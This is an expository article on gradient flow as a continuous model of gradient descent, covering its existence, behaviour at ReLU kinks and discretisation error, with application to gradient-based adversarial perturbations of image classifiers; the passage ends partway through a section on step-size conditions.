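# Gradient flow as a model of gradient descent, and its use in finding adversarial perturbations

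## Classifiers, margins and adversarial perturbations

Gradient descent, the standard way to reduce a function of many variables, repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a short step against it. Gradient flow is the smooth curve that these steps approach as they become shorter. Theorists of neural networks commonly use it as a model of gradient descent because the curve is often easier to analyse than the steps. Most of that work concerns training, but the same mathematics also describes an attack on a trained network. The attack uses the gradient to search for an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to an input that is small relative to the input's size but changes the label the network gives it.

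### The margin function

The simplest classifier chooses between two labels, +1 and −1. Its input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in an image. The classifier computes a single real number f(x) and outputs its sign. The inputs with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. Starting with two labels loses little generality, because one can view a classifier with many labels as an aggregation of binary ones, as *DeepFool* (2015) does in deriving its attack.

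In a neural network, f alternates matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) the nonlinear function is σ(z) = max(0, z), which acts on each coordinate separately and replaces negative values with zero. With three layers and no added constants,

f(x) = W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x)).

The entries of the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weights. As long as x moves without changing the sign of any coordinate inside the network, σ sets the same coordinates to zero, and f is linear in x. So f consists of linear pieces that join continuously, but its slope jumps where two pieces meet.

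Now fix a starting input x₀ and let y be the label the classifier gives it. The margin function is

g(x) = y·f(x).

The margin g(x) = yf(x) is positive at x₀ whichever label x₀ has, and the label flips when g becomes negative. The input gradient ∇g(x) = y∇f(x) gives the margin's rate of change in each of the d input coordinates. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so an attacker moves in the opposite direction. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for training, also computes the input gradient. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the usual search for an adversarial perturbation as descent on g.

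Whether a perturbation δ counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε lets an attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. A perturbation that changes all d coordinates by ε has ℓ∞ norm ε and ℓ2 norm ε√d, so the two norms can differ widely when d is large.

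### Moving the weights and moving the input

Training and attack both follow gradients, and papers often use the same words for both. Training changes the weights while the data stay fixed, usually to lower a loss that penalises small or negative margins on the training examples. An attack changes the input, with the weights fixed, to lower the margin at that input. A theorem about one does not directly apply to the other, because the two searches run over different spaces (a network for small images may have hundreds of inputs and millions of weights) and push the margin in opposite directions.

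The word "margin" can cause confusion. In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) study gradient flow over the weights, so they treat the margin of one data point, which is the label times the output as above, as a function of the weights θ. They mainly study the normalised margin of a whole training set, which is the smallest single-point margin divided by ‖θ‖₂ᴸ, where L is the number of layers in a ReLU network of the kind written above. The division is necessary because doubling every weight in a three-layer network multiplies all its outputs by eight without changing any predicted label. Lyu and Li prove that once the network classifies all its training data correctly with a low enough loss, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases during further training.

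That result is relevant to attacks only through a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance from a training example to the decision boundary. The bound is the normalised margin at the example divided by a cap on how fast the output can change with the input. The margin alone does not give the distance, because the conversion depends on how steeply f varies with the input. For a linear classifier, the conversion is exact.

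### The linear classifier

Let f(x) = w·x. Its input gradient is w everywhere. A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, so it moves x to the boundary when y(w·δ) = −|f(x)|. How short can δ be?

For the ℓ2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality only when δ is parallel to w. The boundary therefore lies at distance

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂,

and the shortest perturbation that reaches it is δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², the orthogonal projection onto the boundary. Any further movement in that direction, however slight, flips the label. For the ℓ∞ norm the attacker should move every coordinate by the full permitted amount, each in the direction that lowers the margin. Since w·sign(w) is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, the distance is

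|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

Take d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Let every weight be +1/28 or −1/28, let ‖x‖₂ = 28, so that a typical coordinate has size 1, and let the margin be 1. Then ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 784/28 = 28, so the boundary is at ℓ2 distance 1 and ℓ∞ distance 1/28, or about 0.036. Because the weights all have the same size, the same perturbation is the smallest in both norms. It shifts each pixel by 1/28, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each pixel changes by only about 4% of its typical size, but the 784 effects on the classifier's output all have the same sign and add up to the entire margin.

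The change to each pixel can be small only because the perturbation is spread over many of them. An attacker who could alter only one pixel in this example would have to change it by 28 units. Daniely and Schacham use a linear classifier of this kind to show why a perturbation that changes few coordinates may still be implausible: the altered values can fall far outside the range of real inputs.

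The margin of a linear classifier has a constant gradient, so gradient descent on it follows the straight line to the nearest boundary point. The step size affects only how far the last step overshoots the boundary.

### The scale ‖x‖/√d

The ℓ2 distance in the example, 1, equals ‖x‖₂/√d. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) call δ an adversarial perturbation when it changes the sign of f and ‖δ‖ is much smaller than ‖x‖. The perturbations they find have length roughly ‖x‖₂/√d because of a property of high-dimensional geometry.

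The squared components of x along any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to ‖x‖₂², so their average is ‖x‖₂²/d. The component of x along a random direction therefore typically has a size of only about ‖x‖₂/√d. The component along w is f(x)/‖w‖₂, and its absolute value is the distance from x to the boundary, so if w points in a random direction, that distance is typically about ‖x‖₂/√d. In high dimension almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to x (in the example the angle between w and x is about 88 degrees), and a boundary perpendicular to such a direction passes close to x. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, state the same fact as an inequality, with ‖∇f(x)‖‖x‖ much larger than |f(x)| for a random linear function.

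The distance is 1/√d as a fraction of the input. That is 3.6% for a 784-pixel digit and about 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 coordinates.

For a trained classifier, ‖x‖/√d is only a reference value for the distance to the boundary. Training turns w towards directions that separate the data, and if w lay exactly along x, the distance would be ‖x‖₂, the maximum for a linear function without an added constant. How close a trained network comes to the random case has to be measured.

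Random noise is a poor attack for the same geometric reason. Only about 1/√d of its length lies along w, so it must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to have the same effect. In the 784-pixel example, the noise would need length 28, which is as long as the image itself. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the √d ratio to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is not too curved.

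### Discovery, and the linearity hypothesis

Attackers were fooling classifiers before deep networks became common. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work from 2004 on spam filters, in which a few well-chosen changes to an email got it past a linear classifier without spoiling the message. Gradient descent on the input came later. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used it to lower the output of a fixed classifier, returning to the permitted region whenever a step left it. The attack evaded detectors of malicious PDF files.

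Later in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep networks for image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses gradients and an estimate of curvature. The method succeeded on every sample they tried. The network labelled every image in one set of photographs an ostrich after changes that a person could hardly notice.

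Their MNIST measurements fit the geometry above. They report distortion as a root-mean-square change per pixel, and multiplying this by 28 gives the ℓ2 norm. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average change of 0.058 per pixel, or 1.6 in ℓ2 norm, was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

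Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals. Two of their results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. A linear classifier was nearly as fragile as the deep network, with perturbations of 0.062 per pixel. Adversarial examples also carried over between networks. When they enlarged the perturbations made for one network to 0.1 per pixel, a second network, trained on entirely different images, misclassified 43% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

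Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linearity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Their argument uses the ℓ∞ calculation above. If a weight vector has n entries of average magnitude m, a perturbation of ε per coordinate can shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of coordinates for fixed ε. Networks built from ReLUs and similar units are piecewise linear by design, because that makes them easy to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they are linear enough overall for the same calculation to apply.

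"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear in their inputs. It uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient. For a linear classifier, this step is provably the worst perturbation within a given per-pixel limit. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and gave an error rate of 89.4% on a deep network. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, though the digits stay readable. For a large network trained on photographs, the paper shows an adversarial example with a change of 0.007. Moving further along the sign direction gave wrong labels over long unbroken stretches, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small, scattered pockets.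 The hypothesis also offers an explanation for why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar effective weights, so they are vulnerable in similar directions.

Taken literally, the linearity hypothesis is false. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where the straight line from an image to its adversarial version passes from one linear piece of the network to the next. The line crossed many pieces, and lines in the FGSM direction tended to cross more than lines in random directions. But a single step can still succeed despite many crossings if the total change in slope is small compared with the slope itself. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the change is this small, with high probability, for a large class of ReLU networks with random weights. The 2019 measurements are therefore compatible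 with the weaker claim that a network is nearly linear over the short distance an attack covers.

Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why the gradient of a trained network points where it does, or why the margin is so small compared with the gradient's length. Researchers still disagree about the reasons. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attribute the sensitive directions to networks storing more concepts than they have dimensions, so that the concepts overlap. In small linear networks built to have this property, a gradient attack found perturbations almost parallel to the ones they predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point instead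 to the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to each class. For a standard network on 32 × 32 colour images, they estimate that this region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, which would put every image close to every class. Both accounts are compatible with near-linearity around a given input.

In practice, gradient descent from an ordinary input regularly reaches a different label, usually within a small distance. Daniely and Schacham wrote in 2020 that it was still not clear why. Biggio and colleagues had warned that the function being minimized is generally not convex, so descent can stop in a flat region where the margin is still positive. A gradient describes the function only at the point where it is computed, and a network's output could in principle level off or turn upward a short way along the path. Gradient flow makes the success of descent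 easier to study because it removes the step size and leaves only the shape of the margin function around the input.

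## Gradient flow: definition, existence and basic properties

Gradient descent on a function g starts at a point x₀ and repeats the step

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇g(x_k),

where the step size η is a positive number. Rearranging gives

(x_{k+1} − x_k)/η = −∇g(x_k).

Suppose each step takes an amount of time η, so that the point x_k belongs to time t = kη. The left side is then an average velocity. Now join the points by straight lines and let η go to zero, taking more and more steps so that they still cover the same stretch of time. The average velocity becomes a derivative, and the zigzag line approaches a curve x(t) that satisfies

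x'(t) = −∇g(x(t)), with x(0) = x₀.

This curve is the gradient flow of g from x₀. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, pass from descent to flow in this way before they analyse training. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, instead start from the differential equation and obtain gradient descent by applying Euler's method to it. This method approximates the solution by repeatedly computing the current velocity and following it in a straight line for a short time.

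The equation has the same form whatever g is. If g is a training loss and x stands for the weights, the flow is an idealised training run. If g is the margin function yf(x) of a network with fixed weights, x(t) is a moving input and the flow is an idealised attack.

### Existence and uniqueness

Elkabetz and Cohen state the standard existence and uniqueness theorem, which says that if ∇g is locally Lipschitz, then exactly one gradient flow starts at x₀, and it either continues for all time or goes off to infinity at some finite time. Locally Lipschitz means that every point has a ball around it and a constant L such that ‖∇g(u) − ∇g(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v in the ball. This condition holds whenever g is twice continuously differentiable.

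A flow can escape to infinity in finite time when it speeds up as it moves outwards. For g(x) = −x³/3 the equation is x' = x², and the solution from x₀ > 0 is x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/x₀. A bound on the gradient rules this out, since a flow whose speed is at most M travels at most Mt in time t. The margin function of a ReLU network has such a bound, because the length of its input gradient is at most the product of the largest factors by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. A flow over inputs therefore never escapes in finite time.

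Uniqueness can fail if the gradient is continuous but not locally Lipschitz. For example, the gradient flow of g(x) = −(2/3)|x|^{3/2} satisfies x' = √x when x ≥ 0. Both x(t) = 0 and x(t) = t²/4 are solutions starting at 0, and a solution can also stay at 0 for any length of time before leaving.

Where the theorem applies, two flows of the same function cannot merge, because the equation run backwards from the meeting point would then have two solutions. A flow therefore cannot reach a point of zero gradient in finite time, because it would merge with the constant flow at that point. It can only approach such a point as t goes to infinity.

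### An exact solution

The simplest case with a minimum is g(x) = λx²/2 in one dimension, with λ > 0. The equation becomes x' = −λx, so

x(t) = x₀e^{−λt} and g(x(t)) = g(x₀)e^{−2λt}.

Gradient descent on the same function multiplies x by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it reaches (1 − ηλ)^k x₀ after k steps. With λ = 1 and x₀ = 1, the flow is at 0.368 at time 1. Two steps of size 0.5 end at 0.25, ten steps of size 0.1 at 0.349, and a hundred steps of size 0.01 at 0.366. With a step size of 3, each step multiplies x by −2 and gradient descent diverges, whereas the flow converges to 0 for any λ > 0.

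In two dimensions the flow usually bends, because the gradient gives the steepest direction at the current point, which need not be the direction of the nearest minimum. For example, suppose g(x) = (x₁² + 10x₂²)/2 and the flow starts at (1, 1). The second coordinate shrinks as e^{−10t} and the first only as e^{−t}, so the flow drops almost straight down towards the x₁-axis and then moves slowly along it towards the origin. Its path is about 1.75 long, while the straight line to the origin has length 1.41.

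The factor e^{−λt} also appears for functions that are not quadratic. A function is λ-convex if subtracting λ‖x‖²/2 from it leaves a convex function, which roughly means that its curvature is at least λ in every direction. Santambrogio (2016), in *{Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein} Gradient Flows*, shows that two flows x and z of such a function satisfy

‖x(t) − z(t)‖ ≤ e^{−λt}‖x(0) − z(0)‖.

The proof differentiates half the squared distance between the two flows and uses the inequality (∇g(u) − ∇g(v))·(u − v) ≥ λ‖u − v‖², which holds at any two points u and v when g is λ-convex. For positive λ, all flows converge to the single minimum. For λ = 0, the ordinary convex case, the distance between them never increases. For negative λ, they can separate exponentially, as they do on g(x) = λx²/2. Negative curvature magnifies the small errors of gradient descent in the same way, which affects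 how closely descent can track the flow.

### How fast the function decreases

By the chain rule, the value of g along any smooth curve changes at the rate ∇g(x)·x'. On a gradient flow x' = −∇g(x), so

d/dt g(x(t)) = −‖∇g(x(t))‖².

The function therefore decreases at every moment until the gradient vanishes. Integrating from time 0 to time t gives the total decrease,

g(x₀) − g(x(t)) = ∫₀ᵗ ‖∇g(x(r))‖² dr.

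Gradient descent has no such guarantee. In the quadratic example with λ = 1 and η = 3, each step quadruples g.

The identity also distinguishes the flow from all other curves. For any curve, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives −∇g·x' ≤ ‖∇g‖‖x'‖ ≤ ½‖∇g‖² + ½‖x'‖², where the second step holds because 2ab ≤ a² + b². Both inequalities become equalities only when x' = −∇g. Santambrogio uses this to define a gradient flow without writing down its equation. A curve is a gradient flow exactly when the total decrease in g along it equals its upper bound, the integral of ½‖∇g‖² + ½‖x'‖².

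### Flow time and flow length

The variable t has no direct meaning for an attacker, who cares how far the input has moved. The flow length s is the distance travelled along the path up to time t,

s(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ‖x'(r)‖ dr = ∫₀ᵗ ‖∇g(x(r))‖ dr.

Since ds/dt = ‖∇g‖, dividing the decrease identity by this speed gives

dg/ds = −‖∇g‖.

The flow lowers g at a rate of ‖∇g‖² per unit of time and ‖∇g‖ per unit of distance s travelled along the path. Parametrizing the flow by s gives dx/ds = −∇g/‖∇g‖, which traces the same path at unit speed. The straight-line distance ‖x(t) − x₀‖ is at most s(t), so an upper bound on the flow's length also bounds the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

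A bound on length gives no bound on time. The flow on x²/2 from x₀ = 1 has total length 1 and takes for ever. Nor does a bound on time alone give a bound on length, because a steep function moves x a long way in a short time. The two quantities are related once the total decrease is known. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

s(t)² ≤ t·(g(x₀) − g(x(t))).

If g is bounded below, the right side is finite at every finite time, so the flow cannot diverge in finite time. Training losses are usually nonnegative, so this argument covers flows over weights, where the gradient bound used above for inputs is not available.

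Length is a better measure for attacks than time because it doesn't change when the classifier is rescaled. Multiplying f by 10 changes no label but multiplies the gradient by 10, so the flow follows the same path to the decision boundary in a tenth of the time. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x with margin g(x₀), the time is g(x₀)/‖w‖² and the length is g(x₀)/‖w‖, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary.

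Many attacks increase a loss such as log(1 + e^{−g}) instead of lowering the margin g directly. With two labels, the gradient of this loss is −∇g/(1 + e^g), which is parallel to the gradient of the margin. Both flows therefore trace the same path, but at a margin of 10 the flow on the loss is about 22,000 times slower. Daniely and Schacham therefore state their theorems about attacks on random networks in terms of flow length.

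Convergence proofs for deep networks also use bounds on path length to show that the weights stay in a region where descent is known to make fast progress, as *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (2019) notes. The paper studies the lengths of both gradient descent and gradient flow paths.

### What the flow leaves out

The gradient flow equation has no step size, so it does not give the number of steps an algorithm needs. Gradient descent needs T/η gradient computations to cover a time T, and this number grows without limit as η goes to zero. Proving that a flow reaches its goal in a short time, or over a short distance, therefore does not by itself prove that an algorithm can do so with few gradient computations. Elkabetz and Cohen call gradient flow "stylized" for this reason. Errors specific to large steps, such as the divergence in the quadratic example, also vanish in this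 limit.

Gradient flow also leaves out the noise of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data at each step. Bach and Chizat note that, under suitable conditions, stochastic gradient descent has the same limit as ordinary gradient descent when the step size η goes to zero. One unit of time contains 1/η steps, and each adds a random error proportional to η. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum is of order √η, which also goes to zero. The omission matters little for an attack on one input of a fixed network, since the attacker can usually compute the input gradient exactly.

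Momentum is a common modification of gradient descent that adds to each step a fixed fraction β of the previous one. While the gradient stays nearly constant, the steps build up to η∇g/(1 − β). As η goes to zero with β fixed, the iterates follow the same path as gradient flow but 1/(1 − β) times as fast, which is ten times for β = 0.9. This limit omits the effects momentum has at ordinary step sizes, such as carrying x past a shallow minimum. Elkabetz and Cohen cite work that alters the flow equation to account for momentum, noise and large steps, but the altered equation is no longer x' = −∇g(x).

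### Kinks in ReLU networks

The existence theorem above requires a locally Lipschitz gradient. The margin function of a ReLU network lacks one because its gradient jumps across the kinks between linear pieces and is undefined on the kinks themselves. Within each piece, the flow moves in a straight line at constant speed, so Euler's method is exact there.

The kinks have zero volume, so a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one. A flow can still run into a kink and stay on it. Consider

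g(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| + x₂/2,

which a small ReLU network can compute, since |x₁| = σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁) and x₂ = σ(x₂) − σ(−x₂). From (1, 0) the flow moves with velocity (−1, −½) and reaches the line x₁ = 0 at time 1. Crossing the line would raise |x₁| again, and on the far side the flow points back. The only way to keep lowering g is to slide along the line, where g has no gradient.

To describe such motion, theorists replace the gradient with a set of vectors. The Clarke subdifferential of g at x, written ∂g(x), is the convex hull of all limits of gradients at nearby points where g is differentiable. The convex hull of a set of vectors contains the vectors themselves and all their weighted averages. If g is continuously differentiable at x, the set contains only ∇g(x). For the ReLU function at 0, as *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) explains, the slope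 is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so the set is the interval [0, 1]. The flow equation becomes the differential inclusion

x'(t) ∈ −∂g(x(t)) for almost every t,

which allows the velocity to be any member of −∂g(x(t)). The words "almost every" allow for the isolated moments at which the flow changes direction. Lyu and Li use this definition for the flow over weights in their work on margins, and it applies without change to the flow over inputs.

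In the sliding example the gradients on the two sides are (1, ½) and (−1, ½). Their convex hull is the segment between them, which contains (0, ½), and sliding with velocity (0, −½) satisfies the inclusion. The flow has thus taken the shortest vector in the set. It does so in general, as Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, show for every function with a suitable chain rule. The chain rule requires that at almost every time the rate of change of g equals v·x' for every v in ∂g(x). Since −x' is itself in the set, the rate is −‖x'‖², and so v·x' = −‖x'‖² for every v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no v can then be shorter than x'. The decrease identity survives in the form

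d/dt g(x(t)) = −m(x(t))²,

where m(x) is the length of the shortest vector in ∂g(x). In the example, g falls at a rate of 1.25 before the flow meets the kink and 0.25 afterwards.

Davis and colleagues show that the chain rule holds for practically every network in use, including ReLU networks, because their graphs consist of finitely many smooth pieces that fit together regularly. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) gives a more recent explanation of the proof. The chain rule can fail for artificial functions, such as one Davis and colleagues cite that oscillates so finely that its Clarke subdifferential is a whole interval at every point.

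### A gradient of length 1 that does not prevent stopping

The absolute value function g(x) = |x| shows how gradient flow on a nonsmooth function can break assumptions in proofs about attacks. Its gradient is −1 for x < 0 and +1 for x > 0, and its Clarke subdifferential at 0 is the interval [−1, 1], which contains 0. The flow from x₀ = 1 moves left at unit speed, reaches 0 at time 1 and stops there, even though the gradient has length 1 at every other point. For functions with a locally Lipschitz gradient, the uniqueness theorem rules out reaching a stationary point in finite time from a different starting point.

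Suppose the margin function is g(x) = 1 + |x|. Its gradient has length 1 wherever it exists, but the flow stops at x = 0 with a margin of 1. The formula dg/ds = −‖∇g‖ would give a margin of zero after a flow length of g(x₀) if it held along the whole path, which it doesn't because g has no gradient at x = 0. To guarantee that the flow keeps going, the proof needs a lower bound on the length of the shortest vector in the Clarke subdifferential, not just on the length of the gradient where it exists.

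Where two linear pieces meet, the flow can stop only if one of their gradients is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions, because otherwise the segment between them does not contain the origin. Where many pieces meet, the convex hull of their gradients can contain 0 in more ways. None of these can occur if every gradient near x lies within distance r of a fixed vector v, with r < ‖v‖. Every average of those gradients then also lies within r of v, so the shortest vector in the hull has length at least ‖v‖ − r. Near-linearity over a ball around the input is a condition of this kind. Daniely and Schacham write the flow on the margin with the ordinary gradient and do not treat the kinks, so their lower bound on the gradient's length needs such an argument as well.

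### Existence without uniqueness

If g is locally Lipschitz, the differential inclusion still has a solution, at least for a short time. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) use this fact for flows over weights and note that the solution may not be unique. The flow over inputs has bounded speed, so its solution extends to all time, as in the smooth case.

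*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of kink by how the flow behaves there. At a "refraction edge", the flow on both sides points the same way across the kink, so the path crosses it and changes direction. In a "valley", the flow on both sides points towards the kink, and the path stays on it. Neither case causes branching. On a "ridge", the flow on both sides points away from the kink. For g(x) = −|x|, a flow that starts at 0 may stay there for any length of time and then leave in either direction. Convex functions have no ridges, and their flows are unique even at kinks.

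Non-uniqueness can change the outcome of training. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) describes a network with one hidden neuron and a single training example, where the neuron starts exactly at its kink. One solution never moves, while another drives the training loss to zero. Both are limits of gradient flows for smoothed versions of the ReLU function, whose slope at the kink is 0 for the first solution and 1 for the second.

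Researchers who need a single path for the weights usually add an assumption. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* assumes that training starts at a point from which the flow does not branch, and proves this only for certain kinds of data. Town and colleagues assume that once the input to a neuron on a training example reaches zero, it stays there. They also take the slope of the ReLU at 0 to be 0, as the neural network library PyTorch does.

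This convention does not always give a member of the Clarke subdifferential. For example, σ(x) − σ(−x) equals x for every x, so its slope at 0 is 1, but the computed slope is 0 if the slope of σ at 0 is set to 0. Gradient descent started at 0 would not move, although the flow would. An attack is unlikely to land on such a point by chance. A theorem about attacks also does not need the flow to be unique. If every vector in the Clarke subdifferential is long enough throughout a ball around the input, the conclusion holds for every solution that starts at that input.

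### A definition by repeated minimisation

Gradient flow has a second definition that does not use the gradient. Santambrogio describes it as the minimising movement scheme. Choose a small number τ and let x_{k+1} be the point x that minimises

g(x) + ‖x − x_k‖²/(2τ).

The first term rewards a low value of g, and the second penalises distance from the current point. If g is differentiable, the gradient of the sum is zero at the minimum, so

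(x_{k+1} − x_k)/τ = −∇g(x_{k+1}).

This method, called the implicit Euler method, differs from gradient descent only in using the gradient at the new point instead of the old one. Santambrogio proves that for continuously differentiable functions bounded below, and for λ-convex ones, the steps converge to a gradient flow as the step size τ goes to zero, at least along a subsequence.

Each step is harder to compute than a step of gradient descent, because it requires solving a minimisation problem, but the steps share more of the flow's properties. The objective of that problem equals g(x_k) at x_k, so its minimum is at most g(x_k), and g never increases. On x²/2 with τ = 3, each step divides x by 4, while gradient descent with the same step size multiplies it by −2. On |x|, each step moves x a distance τ towards 0, or exactly to 0 if |x| ≤ τ. Gradient descent with step size 0.3 from x₀ =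 1 goes to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and then alternates between −0.2 and 0.1 indefinitely.

The scheme uses only the values of g and the distances between points, so it also defines flows in spaces where subtraction and gradients are not defined. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) applies it to probability distributions, with a distance based on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Bach and Chizat describe the training of very wide networks as a flow of this kind on the distribution of the neurons' weights.

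For attacks, it is useful to change the norm in the penalty. When τ is small, g is close to linear over one step, and the Euclidean penalty gives the step −τ∇g(x_k). With the ℓ∞ norm, the best step is −τ‖∇g(x_k)‖₁ sign(∇g(x_k)), which changes every coordinate by the same magnitude, as in the ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the length of each step, which leads to the flow behind signed-gradient attacks.

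## When gradient descent stays close to gradient flow

Gradient descent uses a positive step size η, so it only approximates gradient flow. At a given η, the final distance between the two depends mainly on how long they run and on the curvature of g along the way. The error bounds hold for any smooth g, whether x is a network's weights or an input, but nearly all the experiments track weights during training.

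### The error of Euler's method

Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to the flow equation, so x_k approximates x(kη), and the standard error analysis of Euler's method applies.

Suppose that the gradient has length at most M and Lipschitz constant L. For a twice differentiable function, the second condition means that every eigenvalue of the Hessian lies between −L and L. During the first step, gradient descent keeps the gradient it computed at x₀, while the flow always has the current one. The difference between them after time η is

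x(η) − x₁ = ∫₀^η [∇g(x₀) − ∇g(x(r))] dr.

At time r the flow has moved a distance of at most Mr, so its gradient has changed by at most LMr. Integrating gives the one-step error

‖x(η) − x₁‖ ≤ ½LMη².

Halving the step size divides this error by four but doubles the number of steps. If the errors simply added up, the total would therefore halve. They can also grow, because after the first step the flow and gradient descent are at different points and follow different gradients. Write e_k for the distance ‖x_k − x(kη)‖. One gradient step from each of two points a distance e apart leaves them at most (1 + ηL)e apart, so

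e_{k+1} ≤ (1 + ηL)e_k + ½LMη².

Applying this repeatedly from e₀ = 0 produces a geometric series, and its sum gives, for all k with kη ≤ T,

e_k ≤ ½Mη(e^{LT} − 1).

This is a discrete form of Grönwall's inequality, which bounds any quantity whose growth rate is at most a constant plus a multiple of the quantity.

The constants L and M only need to hold near the flow's path. The path up to time T is closed and bounded, so both constants are finite on the set of points within distance 1 of it. Once η is small enough that the error bound is below 1, gradient descent cannot leave that set before time T. So on every fixed time interval where the flow exists, the distance between gradient descent and the flow shrinks at least in proportion to η.

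The error can grow quickly, as it does for g(x) = −x²/2. From x₀ = 1, the flow is x(t) = e^t, while each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 + η. With η = 0.1, the flow reaches 2.72 at time 1 and gradient descent reaches 2.59, a gap of about 0.12. At time 5 they reach 148.4 and 117.4, a gap of 31. The bound overestimates both gaps, giving 0.23 for T = 1 and 1,094 for T = 5.

In this example, gradient descent differs from the flow only in timing. It moves along the same line, and at time 5 it is where the flow was at time 4.77. Such a lag would not matter to an attacker. In two or more dimensions, though, gradient descent can lag by different amounts in different directions, which takes it off the flow's path.

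### Curvature and the permitted step size

The factor e^{LT} is pessimistic because L measures curvature of either sign, and only negative curvature drives neighbouring flows apart. On g(x) = x²/2, with the same start and step size as before, the gap shrinks from 0.019 at time 1 to 0.0016 at time 5.

A sharper bound treats the two signs separately. Join the points x_k by straight lines and let x̄(t) be the position on this broken line at time t. Between x_k and x_{k+1} the velocity is −∇g(x_k), whereas a flow passing through x̄(t) would have velocity −∇g(x̄(t)). The line has moved at most Mη since x_k, so the two velocities differ by at most LMη. If the curvature of g is at least λ in every direction, the gap D(t) = ‖x(t) − x̄(t)‖ satisfies

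D' ≤ −λD + LMη.

The term −λD comes from the inequality for the distance between two flows of a λ-convex function, and LMη comes from the outdated gradient.

Elkabetz and Cohen use a textbook theorem of this kind to derive a condition on the step size. Fix a time T up to which the flow exists, and a tolerance ρ. Consider all points within ρ of the flow's path up to time T. Let L be the largest absolute value of any Hessian eigenvalue at these points, and M the largest gradient length. Let λ(t) be a lower bound, possibly negative, on the Hessian eigenvalues within ρ of x(t). If gradient descent and the flow both start at x₀, and

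η < ρ / ( LM ∫₀ᵗ exp(−∫ᵣᵗ λ(a) da) dr ) for every t between 0 and T,

then ‖x_k − x(kη)‖ ≤ ρ for every k up to T/η. The outer integral adds up the errors from all earlier times r. The exponential is the factor by which the curvature between r and t has magnified or reduced each of them. The theorem also covers different starting points, in which case the initial gap, magnified in the same way, uses up part of the tolerance.

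A corollary replaces λ(t) with a single lower bound λ for the whole space. It assumes that g is nonnegative and that L bounds the Hessian everywhere. Gradient descent then stays within ρ of the flow up to time T if

- η < cρλ, when λ > 0 (strongly convex);
- η < cρ/T, when λ = 0 (convex);
- η < cρ|λ| / (e^{|λ|T} − 1), when λ < 0 (not convex).

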